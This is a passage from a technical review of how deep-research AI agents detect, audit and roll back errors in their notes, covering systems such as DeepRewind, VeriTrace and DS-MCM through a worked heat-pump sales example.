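On the hard runs, DRIFT found the first error only 7–12% of the time. Picking one of 12 spans at random would be right about 8% of the time. Simple rules based on position may do better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always choosing the last step, or always the first, was a strong baseline on every benchmark it examined. TELBench's main comparison doesn't include such a rule, even though first errors in its failed runs tend to come very early or very late.

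The plain prompt's instruction to prefer a sparse set of spans can't fully explain why DRIFT did better. That instruction would reduce recall, but the plain prompt's precision was also lower (30–43% on the easy runs, against 57–66% for DRIFT). Extra computation doesn't explain DRIFT's results either. With DeepSeek, DRIFT found the first error more than twice as often as Claude Code while using fewer tokens per run (about 18,000 against about 28,000). When the researchers added DRIFT's parts one at a time, the claim ledger brought the largest improvement. Larger Qwen models weren't consistently better auditors than smaller ones.

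Knowing roughly where a run went bad may not be enough to repair it. A repair that starts one span too late leaves the root error in the notes, where it can produce the same conclusions again, and one that starts too early throws away sound work.

### Whether language models notice a planted flaw

Benchmarks for research agents depend heavily on language models as judges, and any automatic audit would too. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on flaws whose type and position were already known. The researchers took runs and reports from capable research agents and had a language model rewrite one step or passage to introduce a single flaw. In one case, the model inserted statistics from a study the agent had never retrieved. In another, it replaced a useful diagnosis of a failed search with a restatement of the goal. Everything outside the edited passage stayed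 the same. Two annotators confirmed that the edited version contained the intended flaw and the original didn't.

This produced 472 pairs, of which 140 concern reasoning, 132 tool use and 200 the finished report. A judge scored the two versions in each pair separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. Among 14 models, the best result was 45.7% for reasoning (GPT-OSS-120B), 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports (both GPT-5.3-Codex).

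A tie counts as a failure, so these judges weren't necessarily doing worse than a coin toss. A judge that gives both versions four out of five fails without having preferred the flawed one. Some of the flaws, such as changing "admits" to "admit", also hardly justify a lower mark. Others are equally small edits but serious, such as replacing selenate with selenite, a different selenium compound, in a claim about fertilising crops.

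Judges did much better when they scored a single step with only the preceding steps as context. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning flaws rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. However, this method gives the judge the altered step, whereas an auditor of a real run would have to check every step to find it. Judging the whole run worked better for faults that depend on wider context, such as a gradual drift away from the question.

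A planted flaw also has no effect on the agent's later steps, because the editor leaves them unchanged. After a real error, the agent may run odd searches or dismiss good evidence, which gives an auditor more to notice. It may also gather material that agrees with the error and makes it look sound. The test therefore measures whether judges detect a local fault, but provides little evidence of whether they can trace one through a run.

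Judges can also miss premature commitments. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested them on customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, where people had confirmed 11 cases of an agent committing too soon. Judges at the level of GPT-4.1 passed 9 to 11 of them. The sample is tiny, the models are old and the task isn't research, but the result is a reason not to assume a second model will catch the problem.

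Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that agents record the evidence for each claim as they work, so that auditors don't have to reconstruct it from a log. Their standard requires that checking a claim take far less effort than producing it. They suggest measuring the share of claims that a reader can trace to sources, the share of citations that support their claims, the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses, and the minutes an expert needs to check a claim. The agent would keep a graph whose links show whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. They argue that bigger models won't make this unnecessary, because a user still needs to know which sources support a claim even when it is correct. Their position paper gives an illustrative example but doesn't test a working research agent.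 The citation measure would also give a perfect score to a report that accurately cites a false page.

### Predicting which commitments will be hard to undo

Some systems repair their notes while research continues, because an audit of a finished run comes too late for that run's report. VeriTrace can correct earlier findings, and DeepRewind (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) withdraws a failed commitment together with what depends on it. The idea goes back to the truth-maintenance systems that the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979. These systems store the reasons for each belief and, when a reason fails, withdraw the beliefs that no longer have support.

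DeepRewind is a software layer on top of LangChain's Open Deep Research that keeps the state of the research as a graph. Some nodes are sources and evidence from outside. The rest are the claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and draft fragments that the agent produces. Links record, for example, that evidence supports or contradicts a claim, that one item depends on another, or that a draft uses a claim. The software marks failed nodes as contested, stale or retracted and never deletes any node, so the history remains available.

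Before the agent commits to a claim, another language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) reads the graph and predicts how the commitment would change it. Abaskohi and colleagues call this a world model, although it predicts changes in the agent's notes, not in the outside world. The model can refer to the sources and evidence but can't create or rewrite them. DeepRewind then uses three quantities between 0 and 1 to estimate how hard the commitment would be to reverse.

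The first is how far the commitment narrows the hypotheses. Entropy, H, measures how evenly belief is spread over the K competing hypotheses, so the narrowing is the predicted drop in entropy,

κ = (H_before − H_after) / log K.

Information loss, λ, is the share of the evidence about the claim that contradicts it, with each item weighted by its strength and the reliability of its source. Recovery cost, γ, grows with the number of later items the agent would have to retract and redo. In the experiments, it is 0.15 per item, up to a maximum of 1.

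The risk also depends on whether later research is likely to reveal a mistake. If TC is the estimated chance that it will, then

risk = (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − TC),

and DeepRewind blocks the commitment if the risk exceeds 0.35. It also blocks any claim with substantial evidence on both sides and a belief close to even. After a block, the agent can gather more evidence, keep several hypotheses open or reword the claim.

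Suppose the heat-pump agent is about to accept 400,000 as last year's sales. It considers a boom and moderate growth equally likely, and accepting the figure would change these to 90% and 10%, so κ is 0.53. It hasn't found any contradicting evidence, so λ is 0. The world model predicts that six later items will depend on the figure, so γ is 0.9. The average of the three is 0.48. If the plan includes a visit to the statistics office and TC is 0.5, the risk is 0.24 and DeepRewind allows the commitment. If nothing in the plan would test the figure and TC is 0.2, the risk is 0.38 and DeepRewind blocks it.

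The example shows how much depends on the estimate of TC. In principle, TC should fall toward the end of a run because little research remains that could expose a falsehood. That would make DeepRewind strictest about late claims, and Zhu and colleagues found that agents were most likely to adopt a planted claim late in a run.

### What DeepRewind rolls back

After a commitment, DeepRewind checks it against each new piece of evidence. It calculates belief in a claim as

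belief = σ(b + S − C),

where S is the total weight of the supporting evidence, C that of the contradicting evidence, and b a starting value. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. A rollback begins when a sufficiently reliable source clearly contradicts the claim and belief in it drops below 0.5.

The software then retracts the commitment and any justification that served only that commitment. It marks dependent plan steps and draft passages as stale, and dependent hypotheses and assumptions as stale, contested or retracted. It reopens the original claim if the agent can still investigate it. The rollback follows fixed rules and needs no further call to a language model. In the heat-pump run, the agent should no longer rely on the 150% growth, the forecast or any draft paragraph about the boom.

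A rollback keeps findings that have other support. The official figure of 160,000 sales two years ago came from a separate source, and the subsidy page still describes the subsidy accurately. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses a similar rule for agents with long-term memory, keeping a claim if sound evidence supports it independently of the faulty item. The paper notes that "sound" means only that nobody has diagnosed the evidence as faulty, so a claim can survive a rollback when its remaining support is a second error that the system hasn't found.

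Copied sources can also prevent a rollback. Let b be 0, and suppose the blog has a reliability of 0.6 and the statistics office 0.95, both with a link strength of 0.9. With one blog, S is 0.54 and C is 0.86, so belief falls to 0.42 and the rollback begins. If two other sites have copied the blog and DeepRewind treats them as separate evidence, S is 1.62, so belief is 0.68 and the rollback does not begin. DeepRewind removes duplicate web addresses, but its formula does not discount copies at different addresses.

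### Scores, intervals and costs

Abaskohi and colleagues compared DeepRewind with unmodified Open Deep Research on two benchmarks of 100 tasks each, DRBench and LiveDRBench, and ran every configuration three times. Each task has a list of insights a good report should contain. Recall is the percentage of those insights that the report includes, and precision is the percentage of the report's insights that match the list. The table shows recall without and with DeepRewind, and the gain in percentage points with its 95% interval.

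| Backbone model | DRBench | Gain | LiveDRBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.2 → 19.6 | 3.4 (1.8 to 5.0) | 13.8 → 17.1 | 3.3 (1.5 to 5.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 → 40.3 | 3.8 (2.1 to 5.5) | 31.8 → 35.6 | 3.8 (1.9 to 5.7) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.6 → 28.1 | 3.5 (1.7 to 5.3) | 20.8 → 24.3 | 3.5 (1.4 to 5.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 29.8 → 33.5 | 3.7 (1.9 to 5.5) | 25.4 → 29.0 | 3.6 (1.6 to 5.6) |

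Precision rose by 2.8 to 3.3 points, and none of its intervals included zero either. DeepRewind consulted the world model 4.8 times per task on average. It used 6.5% more input tokens and 4.2% more output tokens than the baseline and took 14% longer.

DeepRewind's improvement is modest but consistent, and the method adds little overhead. The reported gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried a small number of settings and reported the best one. All the DeepRewind agents also had help from GPT-4o, which the baseline lacked. But access to a better model probably doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-4o was the weakest of the four backbones and the gain was about the same for all of them.

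Most of the benefit came from blocking commitments. With GPT-4o on DRBench, rollback alone raised recall from 16.2% to 17.8%, blocking alone raised it to 19.0%, and both together raised it to 19.6%. Keeping the graph without acting on it made almost no difference (16.3%). Preventing a bad commitment seems to work better than repairing one, although Abaskohi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these comparisons. The supervising agent also ran for at most ten rounds, so errors had limited time to spread before a rollback.

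DeepRewind also reduced premature commitments, which are accepted commitments that later evidence in the same run invalidates. With GPT-4o, the rate fell from 31.7% to 13.1% in ordinary runs, and from 46.4% to 20.2% when the agent was made to start from the least plausible of five answers. The paper's headline reduction of 59.1% matches the average over three such starting conditions, all with GPT-4o.

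This measure counts a false commitment as premature only if the agent later finds strong evidence against it, so an agent that never looks for such evidence can score well. The measure also uses the same thresholds as the rollback trigger, so three copies of the false blog could keep both from detecting the heat-pump error.

A separate experiment inserted artificial evidence before the research began and measured how often each system avoided adopting the inserted position without independent web support. When the evidence contradicted the proposition under study, the baseline succeeded in 38.2% of runs and DeepRewind in 76.0%. When the evidence supported the proposition, the figures were 43.8% and 72.4%. DeepRewind considerably reduced this error in these tests, but about a quarter of its runs still adopted the inserted position without independent support.

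### Conclusions that outlive their reasons

Abaskohi and colleagues describe three recurring sources of failure. The world model can underestimate how much will depend on a commitment, especially when later plans or draft passages depend on it only implicitly. Reliable but incomplete evidence can make a commitment look safe, as in the heat-pump example, where λ was 0 because the agent hadn't yet opened the page that contradicted the blog. A rollback can also leave an outdated conclusion in place because its link to the failed commitment is missing or has the wrong type.

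The last of these is the hardest to notice. Suppose the heat-pump agent infers an installer shortage from the 150% growth, then finds a page on how long installers take to train and records only that page as the reason for the shortage. When the statistics office's figure arrives, DeepRewind retracts the 400,000 and marks the growth rate as stale. The shortage claim remains because the graph has no record that it depended on either number. It may even look more trustworthy than before, since it has survived a correction and has an accurate source attached.

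Nobody has measured how often DeepRewind's graph lacks such links. The benchmarks have no correct graphs to compare against, so Abaskohi and colleagues evaluated the finished reports, not the graph or the world model's predictions. Using GPT-5.4 as the world model raised GPT-4o's recall on DRBench only from 19.6% to 20.1%, so a better world model alone doesn't seem to remove the main limits.

A complete record of what each conclusion depends on can greatly reduce how often an agent acts on conclusions that no longer hold. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested agents that had to decide, after long simulated chats, which items to publish. Some items were no longer acceptable because something they depended on had failed. An agent that stored facts separately published 62% of these items, each based on a record that was true when the agent wrote it.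 An agent using Tether, a memory that stores the exact versions of the facts behind each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion if any of them fails, published 0.3%. Tether also needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything.

The 0.3% applies to histories that stated each relation together with the conclusion, which research notes often don't do. Supplying the links afterwards is hard. Annotators provided the dependencies for the tests of *PACMI* (2026), another descendant of Doyle's truth-maintenance systems, and the paper leaves inferring them from ordinary text to future work. *TRACE* (2026) has a language model look for implicit dependencies and then verify each one, but it doesn't guarantee that it finds them all. A research agent could state its reasons whenever it records a conclusion, which would take less work than searching for them later. But the reasons a model writes down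 may omit the figure that prompted the conclusion, as the installer note did.

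## Feedback loops that check and revise the notes during a run

When a claim fails, DeepRewind withdraws it from the notes. Other systems also use the results of each search to decide what to look for next, or to reconsider how they divided up the question. All of this requires the abilities that psychologists call monitoring and control. In the framework that Nelson and Narens published in 1990, one level of the mind does a task while a second level watches it. The second level learns how the work is going through monitoring and changes the work through control. A research agent is monitoring when it notices that a blog is its only source for a sales figure, and it exercises control if it then searches for an official figure.

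An agent can recognize that its evidence is weak without acting on it. SpiqaDR often noted that its pages were irrelevant but still gave a confident answer. An agent can also check its evidence without judging how reliable the source is, for example by running a second search on every figure. This will catch some errors, but the agent spends as much effort on a statistics office's numbers as on a blog's.

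Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested how well 20 language models connect the two. The models answered short questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The main measure was

P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right),

so a model scores zero if it withdraws right and wrong answers equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, at 39 percentage points. Five models kept nearly all their answers and scored about zero. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although it got every question right in four of the five sets. Cacioli sees the five confident models as consistent with monitoring without control. But a model may also keep a wrong answer because it has no idea that the answer is wrong, and its choices would look the same.

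In another task, the models chose whether to answer directly for full credit if correct, take a hint for half credit if correct, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, so Cacioli classes it as a model that monitors but doesn't regulate. That classification may be unfair, because answering directly has a higher expected score than taking a hint whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and Sonnet averaged 0.91 on this task. The evidence is clearer that accurate models aren't always good at spotting their own errors. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but only ninth for withdrawing wrong answers more often than right ones.

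### The graph that VeriTrace keeps

VeriTrace builds monitoring and control into the software around the model. It divides the work among several roles, each filled by a language model. A planner chooses the next action, searchers query the web, a reader extracts findings from each page, and a graph manager works those findings into the notes. The planner receives summaries of the findings and their quality scores, but not the original quotations.

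The notes form a graph. Each concept holds the criteria that the research still has to meet, the findings so far, two quality scores and a state. Each edge between concepts holds a question to investigate, the criteria for its latest search, a history of attempts (at most three) and a status. Some criteria are core, meaning that the concept isn't resolved without them, and others are supplementary. The state of a concept is

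- *unknown* if it has no findings
- *partial* if it has findings but they leave at least one core criterion unmet
- *known* if the findings meet every core criterion.

In the heat-pump example, the graph might have a concept called "national sales" with two core criteria, sales last year and sales the year before. If the agent finds only last year's figure, the concept is partial.

This rule does not depend on credibility, so a blog that supplies the last missing number can make a concept known just as the statistics office can. The rule for ending the research is even looser, because the software lets the planner finish once every concept has at least one finding. A prompt also instructs the planner to explore or remove any remaining edges. After 70 minutes, the software blocks new searches and deletes the concepts that are still unknown so that the system can write a report. VeriTrace's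 strictest checks therefore concern coverage, and protection against poor sources has to come from the feedback loops.

### Sorting each finding

Zhao and colleagues call the first loop interpretive update. Before a search, the planner sets criteria for what the search should find. The reader then goes through each page and either answers a criterion or marks it as a gap. Every answer needs a verbatim quotation of 200 to 500 characters from the page, and another model call checks that the answer matches the quotation. This should catch many misreadings, such as recording drivers' plans to drive less as a fall in traffic, but it can't catch a false statement that the reader copied correctly.

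The reader also lists relevant things on the page that no criterion asked for. Zhao and colleagues keep this list separate so that the planner's expectations don't filter out surprises. The graph manager then compares the new material with the concept's criteria and existing findings, and sorts it into four kinds:

- A *satisfying* finding answers a criterion, which the manager then removes from the list of unmet ones.
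- A *redundant* finding repeats something in the notes, so the manager doesn't add it again.
- A *contradictory* finding conflicts with an earlier one. The manager records both claims, which one it keeps and why.
- An *unexpected* finding would help answer the user's question but falls outside every criterion.

Unmet criteria remain attached to the concept and guide its next search. The manager also records when information is confirmed to be missing, such as any public record of a partnership, so that the agent doesn't keep looking for it.

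Suppose the first search for heat-pump sales returns only the blog, which gives 400,000 for last year and describes a boom. The reader finds a matching quotation, and the manager marks the figure as satisfying one criterion. Because the boom is unexpected, the planner adds a concept for its causes. The false figure is now in the notes, even though the loop has worked correctly so far.

### Choosing the next search

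The second loop, deviation feedback, compares what a search returned with what the planner asked for. The reader rates every accessible page from 1 to 5 on five qualities: how current it is (c), how relevant (r), how authoritative (α), how accurate (β), and whether its purpose is to inform or to promote something (ρ). These come from a checklist for judging sources that Sarah Blakeslee published in 2004. VeriTrace combines them into two scores,

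relevance score = 0.30c + 0.70r,

credibility score = 0.40α + 0.35β + 0.25ρ,

and averages each score over the pages it has read for the concept. If the blog gets 5 for currency and relevance, 2 for authority and accuracy, and 3 for purpose, its relevance score is 5.0 and its credibility score is 2.25.

VeriTrace also records whether a paywall, login or other barrier blocked access to a page, and rates the strength of the unexpected findings as none, weak, moderate or strong. The planner uses these four signals to choose one of five strategies. It goes down the table and uses the first row that applies.

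| What the searches returned | Strategy | Next search |
|---|---|---|
| At least one blocked page | Substitute | The same information in a more accessible type of source |
| Relevance and credibility both 3.5 or higher | Exploit | A narrower question in the same type of source |
| Relevance 3.5 or higher, credibility lower | Verify | The same question in a more authoritative type of source |
| Relevance below 3.5, unexpected findings at least moderate | Pivot | A question about one of the unexpected findings |
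| Anything else | Explore | Broader keywords or another language |

A single quality score would not work here, because an authoritative page on the wrong topic and a relevant page from a poor source might both get a middling score, even though the agent should respond to them differently.

The blog's scores lead to the verify strategy, so the planner searches official sources for last year's sales. It finds the statistics office's page, which gives 200,000 for last year and 160,000 for the year before. The manager records the 200,000 as a contradiction, replaces the blog's figure with it and notes that the new source is official. The 160,000 meets the other core criterion, so the concept becomes known.

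This loop would have failed if the first search had also returned a market report behind a paywall. The substitute row would then have applied, because it comes first and a single blocked page triggers it. The substitute strategy accepts less authoritative sources, such as a press release in place of a paywalled paper, so the planner would have looked for more sources like the blog when it needed a better one.

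The verify strategy also has a fallback for topics that lack authoritative sources. If a second round still produces a low credibility score, the planner accepts the relevant sources and relies on how many of them agree. In the heat-pump case, the agreeing sources might be two sites that rewrote the blog's article. A filter removes search results whose titles and snippets look like duplicates, but reworded copies could easily get through. The agent that checked finished reports in the MisKnow-Agent tests faced a similar risk, since its searches could return more of the planted documents.

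Another weakness of the accuracy rating is that an early error can make the sources that would correct it look less credible. A page gets full marks only if it has no factual errors "against the cognitive graph", meaning it doesn't conflict with the notes. When the notes contain the blog's 400,000, the statistics office's correct figure looks like an error. If the office's page gets 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, its credibility score drops from 5.0 to 3.6, barely above the threshold. A trade association's page with the correct figure but less authority could fall below the threshold.

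### Revising the questions

Sometimes a better search isn't enough because the agent is asking the wrong question. If several searches on an edge keep failing in the same way, or contradictions build up, the planner can propose a change to the graph instead of another search. Zhao and colleagues call this third loop schema revision. It has five operations:

- *Concretise* divides a general concept into specific ones. For example, "technology routes" in robotics might become four concepts, one for each approach.
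- *Augment* adds a concept that the original plan left out.
- *Rotate* (the paper's name for it is also "pivot") reorganises the graph around things instead of their properties. If the plan has separate questions about technology, market share and supply risk for each of four kinds of chip, but each source covers all three for one kind, twelve searches become four.
- *Prune* removes an irrelevant concept.
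- *Correct* rewrites the plans that rest on a refuted premise.

Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which the user asked how the world's wealthiest governments invest. The planner had planned to list governments and then research two general topics, how they manage their wealth and how they allocate it. The first search produced 13 findings and showed that sources usually cover both topics for one investor at a time. The planner therefore replaced the two topics with four investors, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund and Japan's pension fund, and halved the number of planned searches from eight to four. The revision made the research more efficient, but no finding had turned out to be false, so the case doesn't show how well VeriTrace recovers from an error.

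The *correct* operation handles such errors. When evidence refutes a premise at concept n, the planner identifies every concept reachable from n in the graph. The graph manager then rewrites those concepts' questions and criteria but leaves their findings unchanged. In the paper's example, an agent researching a company's strategy learns that another firm acquired the company in late 2024. The graph manager changes later questions about the company's partnerships and finances to ask about its role within the new owner.

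In the heat-pump run, the planner detects the contradiction over last year's sales and proposes a correction. The manager changes the question from "What caused the boom?" to "What explains growth of 25%?" The agent might then investigate why a generous subsidy had so little effect.

This works because the agent hadn't yet researched the causes. If it had, and the notes already said that the subsidy caused the boom, the correction would leave that finding in place. It might not change the question either, because the simplified prompt that Zhao and colleagues publish lets the manager edit only edges that the agent hasn't searched yet and concepts that have no findings. The formula for *correct* covers everything downstream, but under this prompt the correction affects only work the agent hasn't done yet.

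The edges also have to connect the right concepts. If the agent filed its conclusion about an installer shortage under a concept with no path from national sales, the correction would not reach it. DeepRewind has a similar problem when its graph lacks a link.

VeriTrace limits the damage a bad revision can do. The software saves a copy of the graph before any change. The manager must refuse to delete a concept that the user named or that already has findings. It must also refuse to prune a concept just because it has been hard to search, which stops the agent from dropping the hardest part of the question. If a change cuts some concepts off from the user's question, the manager has five rounds to reconnect them. If it fails, the software restores the saved copy.

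### Why old findings stay

VeriTrace lets the agent change its plans much more freely than its findings. If f_t is the set of findings on a concept at step t, then once the set isn't empty,

f_(t+1) ⊇ f_t.

The agent can add findings but can't remove any. It can remove an entry only if the entry turns out not to be a subject of the research, such as an organisation the manager listed by mistake. Even then, the quotations remain in a separate evidence store, from which nothing can be deleted.

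The rule keeps good evidence from being lost when a model judges badly. If the manager had trusted the blog over the statistics office, the official figure would still be on record, and a later search could reverse the decision. The 13 findings about governments also remained after that graph was reorganised. Without the rule, a model that misunderstood the question could delete sound work along with its old plan.

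The drawback is that bad findings remain too. The contradiction record marks the blog's 400,000 as rejected, but nothing marks the claim that the subsidy caused the boom, because no source contradicted it directly. DeepRewind would label that claim as stale if its graph recorded that the claim depended on the rejected figure. In VeriTrace, the models that outline and write the report have to detect without such a label that the claim no longer makes sense.

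The rejected figure might also re-enter the report as a citation. For each point in a section, a planning model chooses two to five pieces of evidence from an index that lists the criterion each piece addresses, but not its text. The index lists both the blog and the statistics office under last year's sales, so the planning model could pick both. The model that writes the section receives the quotations and may detect that they disagree. Software removes citations to evidence that wasn't chosen for the section, but it would keep a citation to the blog if the planning model had picked it.

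### The judgements inside the loops

VeriTrace makes the checks explicit, but language models still carry out most of them. They decide whether a finding meets a criterion, whether two findings conflict, how credible a page is and whether the plan needs revision. Even the table of strategies is an instruction in the planner's prompt. Software enforces only simpler rules, such as the limit on attempts and the ban on finishing while a concept is still unknown.

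The models in these roles may also miss the same errors. In the versions of VeriTrace that run on Qwen models, the planner and the graph manager use the same model. If that model accepts the blog's claims as the planner, it may well accept them again as the graph manager, even when it compares the blog with a better source.

The run on government investors contains a mistake of this kind. The planner ended the search on the grounds that more searching couldn't fill the remaining gaps. One of them was the share of revenue from coal at which Norway's fund excludes a company. According to the planner, the fund described its policy only in qualitative terms. But the agent had already retrieved the fund's guidelines, which the finished report cites for a threshold of 30%. The mistake did no harm, since the writing model used the evidence anyway. In another run, a similar mistake could end the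 research before the agent found the answer.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers for revising the graph are heuristic and that the system can't fully prevent bias from early search results. The loops seem to help, since report quality fell when the researchers removed any one of them. But this test measured the quality of the whole report, not how often the manager sorted a finding correctly or the planner chose the right strategy.

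### Other ways to regulate a run

Three other designs put their checks in different places. DS-MCM, described in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), monitors the model's uncertainty. *RhinoInsight* (Lei, Si and colleagues, 2025) controls the plan and the evidence. The business research system in *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the information available to each step and sets conditions for stopping.

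| Design | What it checks | When | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-MCM | Whether the model's uncertainty fits the variety of its sources | At every step, with a slower review if something looks wrong | Average accuracy up by 5 to 14 points on three backbone models |
| RhinoInsight | Whether goals are clear, and which evidence best supports the text | Before the search, then during search and drafting | GAIA accuracy up from 58.3% to 68.9% |
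| Choubey and colleagues' system | Whether each step has gathered the evidence it needs | During each step | Share of detailed, usable answers up from 73.7% to 82.1% |

### Comparing the model's uncertainty with its sources

DS-MCM checks whether an agent's confidence matches how far its sources agree. An agent that is unsure when its sources agree may have misunderstood them, and one that is confident when they disagree may have committed to an answer too early.

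After each search, it groups the top five pages by similarity of meaning. If p_i is the share of the results in group i, the searching entropy is

SE = −Σ p_i log p_i.

With equally weighted pages, SE is 0 when all five fall into one group, 0.50 when four do and one stands apart, and 1.61 when every page is different. The reasoning entropy, RE, is the average uncertainty in the model's choice of each word as it reasons. Sun and colleagues use steps from earlier successful runs to estimate how much reasoning uncertainty is normal for a given variety of sources, with a straight line a·SE + b. The monitor flags a step if

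|RE − (a·SE + b)| > 2σ,

where σ is the typical spread around the line. If the spread follows a normal distribution, the monitor will flag about 5% of sound steps as well.

A flagged step goes to a slower monitor, a separate language model that compares the step with two similar steps from successful runs and two from failed ones. The monitor decides whether the agent has made an error and, if so, suggests a correction. The suggestion becomes part of the agent's instructions for the next step, but the monitor doesn't change or withdraw anything in the notes.

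This design could easily miss the heat-pump error. The blog and the statistics office both discuss annual heat-pump sales, so their pages may be similar enough to be grouped together even though one figure is twice the other. The searching entropy would then be low, and three copies of the blog would look even more consistent. If the model is also confident, DS-MCM will detect nothing unusual.

Sun and colleagues tested DS-MCM on four sets of short-answer questions. They compared it with an ordinary critic, a language model that reviewed every step without the entropy check or the examples from earlier runs.

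| Backbone model | Alone | With critic | With DS-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| MiroThinker 8B | 44.5 | 45.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.2 | 34.8 | 41.1 |

The figures are average accuracy in percent. DS-MCM added 3–7% to the running time, compared with 12–22% for the critic, because it ran the slow review only on flagged steps.

The examples from earlier runs account for much of the gain on the strongest backbone. On BrowseComp-Plus, Tongyi DeepResearch got 51% right by itself, 53% with DS-MCM but no examples, and 62% with the full system. GPT-5.2 wrote the lessons stored with those examples, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's advice. Qwen3 made most of its gain without the examples, apparently because an agent that starts with a low score benefits from almost any review. It rose from 5% to 23% without them and to 29% with them.

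The examples are also imperfect because Sun and colleagues labelled every step in a run as good if the run succeeded and bad if it failed. Even an excellent search is therefore labelled bad if a later mistake made the run fail. The lessons still carried over to new questions. Tongyi DeepResearch reached 60% on BrowseComp-Plus when the examples came from GAIA, a different benchmark.

In a separate test, models had to find the step that caused a failure in a recorded run. GPT-5 did best of the five models tested. Giving it similar examples to refer to raised its accuracy from 19% to 29% on runs from a hand-built agent system, and from 14% to 51% on runs from automatically generated systems. Two annotators also reviewed the suggestions that the slow monitor made during research and agreed that 73–80% were reasonable, so the monitor sometimes gives an agent poor advice.

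### Checking the plan and the evidence

RhinoInsight begins checking before it has any evidence. It turns the user's request into a list of verifiable goals, which a person or a language model reviews. Vague goals are rewritten or split, and the system then builds an outline from the list. For example, adding "from an official source" to the goal "find last year's heat-pump sales" would give the agent a reason to reject the blog.

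The second check, an evidence audit, runs during the search and again during drafting. RhinoInsight stores search results with their source, date and a confidence rating, links them to parts of the outline, and updates the outline as results arrive. At each step, the agent receives the question, its current goals, the relevant part of the notes and a little about its last action. When it drafts the report, a critic ranks the evidence for each passage by relevance, quality, timeliness and consistency. The blog should rank low on quality, but it may rank high on consistency if several pages repeat its figure.

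Lei and colleagues tested the checklist and the audit on DeepConsult, a set of business research tasks in which each report is compared with one from OpenAI's system. RhinoInsight won 18% of these comparisons with neither part, 30% with the checklist alone, 31% with the audit alone and 69% with both. On a 10-point scale, the checklist alone raised the average score by 1.66 points, the audit alone by 1.80, and both together by 3.17. The combined gain is slightly less than the sum, so the scores don't support the idea that the two parts strengthen each other. The win rate probably jumped because using both turned many ties into narrow wins.

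On GAIA, the two parts raised the number of correct answers from 60 to 71 out of 103. Lei and colleagues conclude that this kind of control reduces the spread of errors, but neither test tracks an error from one step to the next, so the improvement could come from clearer goals even if false findings spread as easily as before.

### Limiting what each step can see

Choubey and colleagues built their system at Salesforce to prepare sales staff for meetings with customers. Before searching, it writes a detailed outline of what the report must cover, so that easily found material doesn't determine the plan. It then divides the work into steps and records which ones need the results of others. For example, matching a product to a customer's problems requires research on both the product and the customer, but those two research steps can run at the same time. Each step receives only the results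 it depends on.

This limits how far a false finding can spread. In the heat-pump run, the forecast would receive the blog's sales figure because it needs one, but a step on how installers train would not. If every step received all the earlier notes, the false boom might influence the research on training too. The forecast is still exposed, though, because this arrangement doesn't check whether the sales figure is true.

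Choubey and colleagues compared their system with a version that ran the steps one after another and gave each step all the earlier results. They tested both on reports about ten customers, and mainly measured the share of 124 checklist questions that a report answered in enough detail to use. The full system scored 82.1% and took 47 minutes per report, while the sequential version scored 76.4% and took 222 minutes. The sequential version changed both the amount of context and the order of the work, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They also didn't measure whether fewer errors spread.

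The design also requires the agent to list, before each step, the information it must find, and to keep searching until it judges that it has enough. This requirement made a larger difference. Without it, the share of usable answers fell to 73.7%, and public web searches dropped from 327 to 224. Agents evidently stopped too soon when they had no definition of "enough". But a false figure can also satisfy the agent's list, just as the blog can satisfy a criterion in VeriTrace.

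Restricting context has its own drawback, because one step may find evidence that another needs. Suppose the step on subsidies opens a government page that mentions sales of 200,000 heat pumps. The forecasting step won't receive this figure unless the plan connects the two steps. The system reviews its results and revises the plan between rounds of work, so it could add the connection. After a fixed number of rounds, however, it stops revising the plan and carries out the remaining steps. If the correct figure turns up after that, the forecast will still use the figure from the blog.

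## Whether larger models make up for missing checks

A designer who doesn't want to build feedback loops can run the agent on a stronger model instead. In the heat-pump example, a stronger model might treat the blog as a weak source for national sales and look for an official figure without being instructed to. Zhao and colleagues think this happens often and is a core reason why deep research seems to need such large models.

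Their evidence is mainly scores for finished reports, and a stronger model can raise those scores in several ways. It might never write down the blog's false figure of 400,000. It might write the figure down and later correct it, as the missing check would have done (substitution). Or it might keep the figure and write a clearer, more perceptive report around it (masking).

| What the stronger model does | New errors | Share of errors it corrects | Report score |
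|---|---|---|---|
| Makes fewer mistakes | Fall | Unchanged | Rises |
| Supplies the missing checks (substitution) | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |
| Writes better reports around its errors (masking) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |

A real model may do some of each. Substitution makes a report more trustworthy, while masking only makes its errors harder for the user to notice. Telling them apart requires counting the errors inside the runs, or giving strong and weak models the same false claim and seeing how often it survives.

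A test that looks only at results can't do this. If "clean" means that a run contains no harmful error, then

P(right) = P(clean) × P(right | clean) + P(error) × P(right | error).

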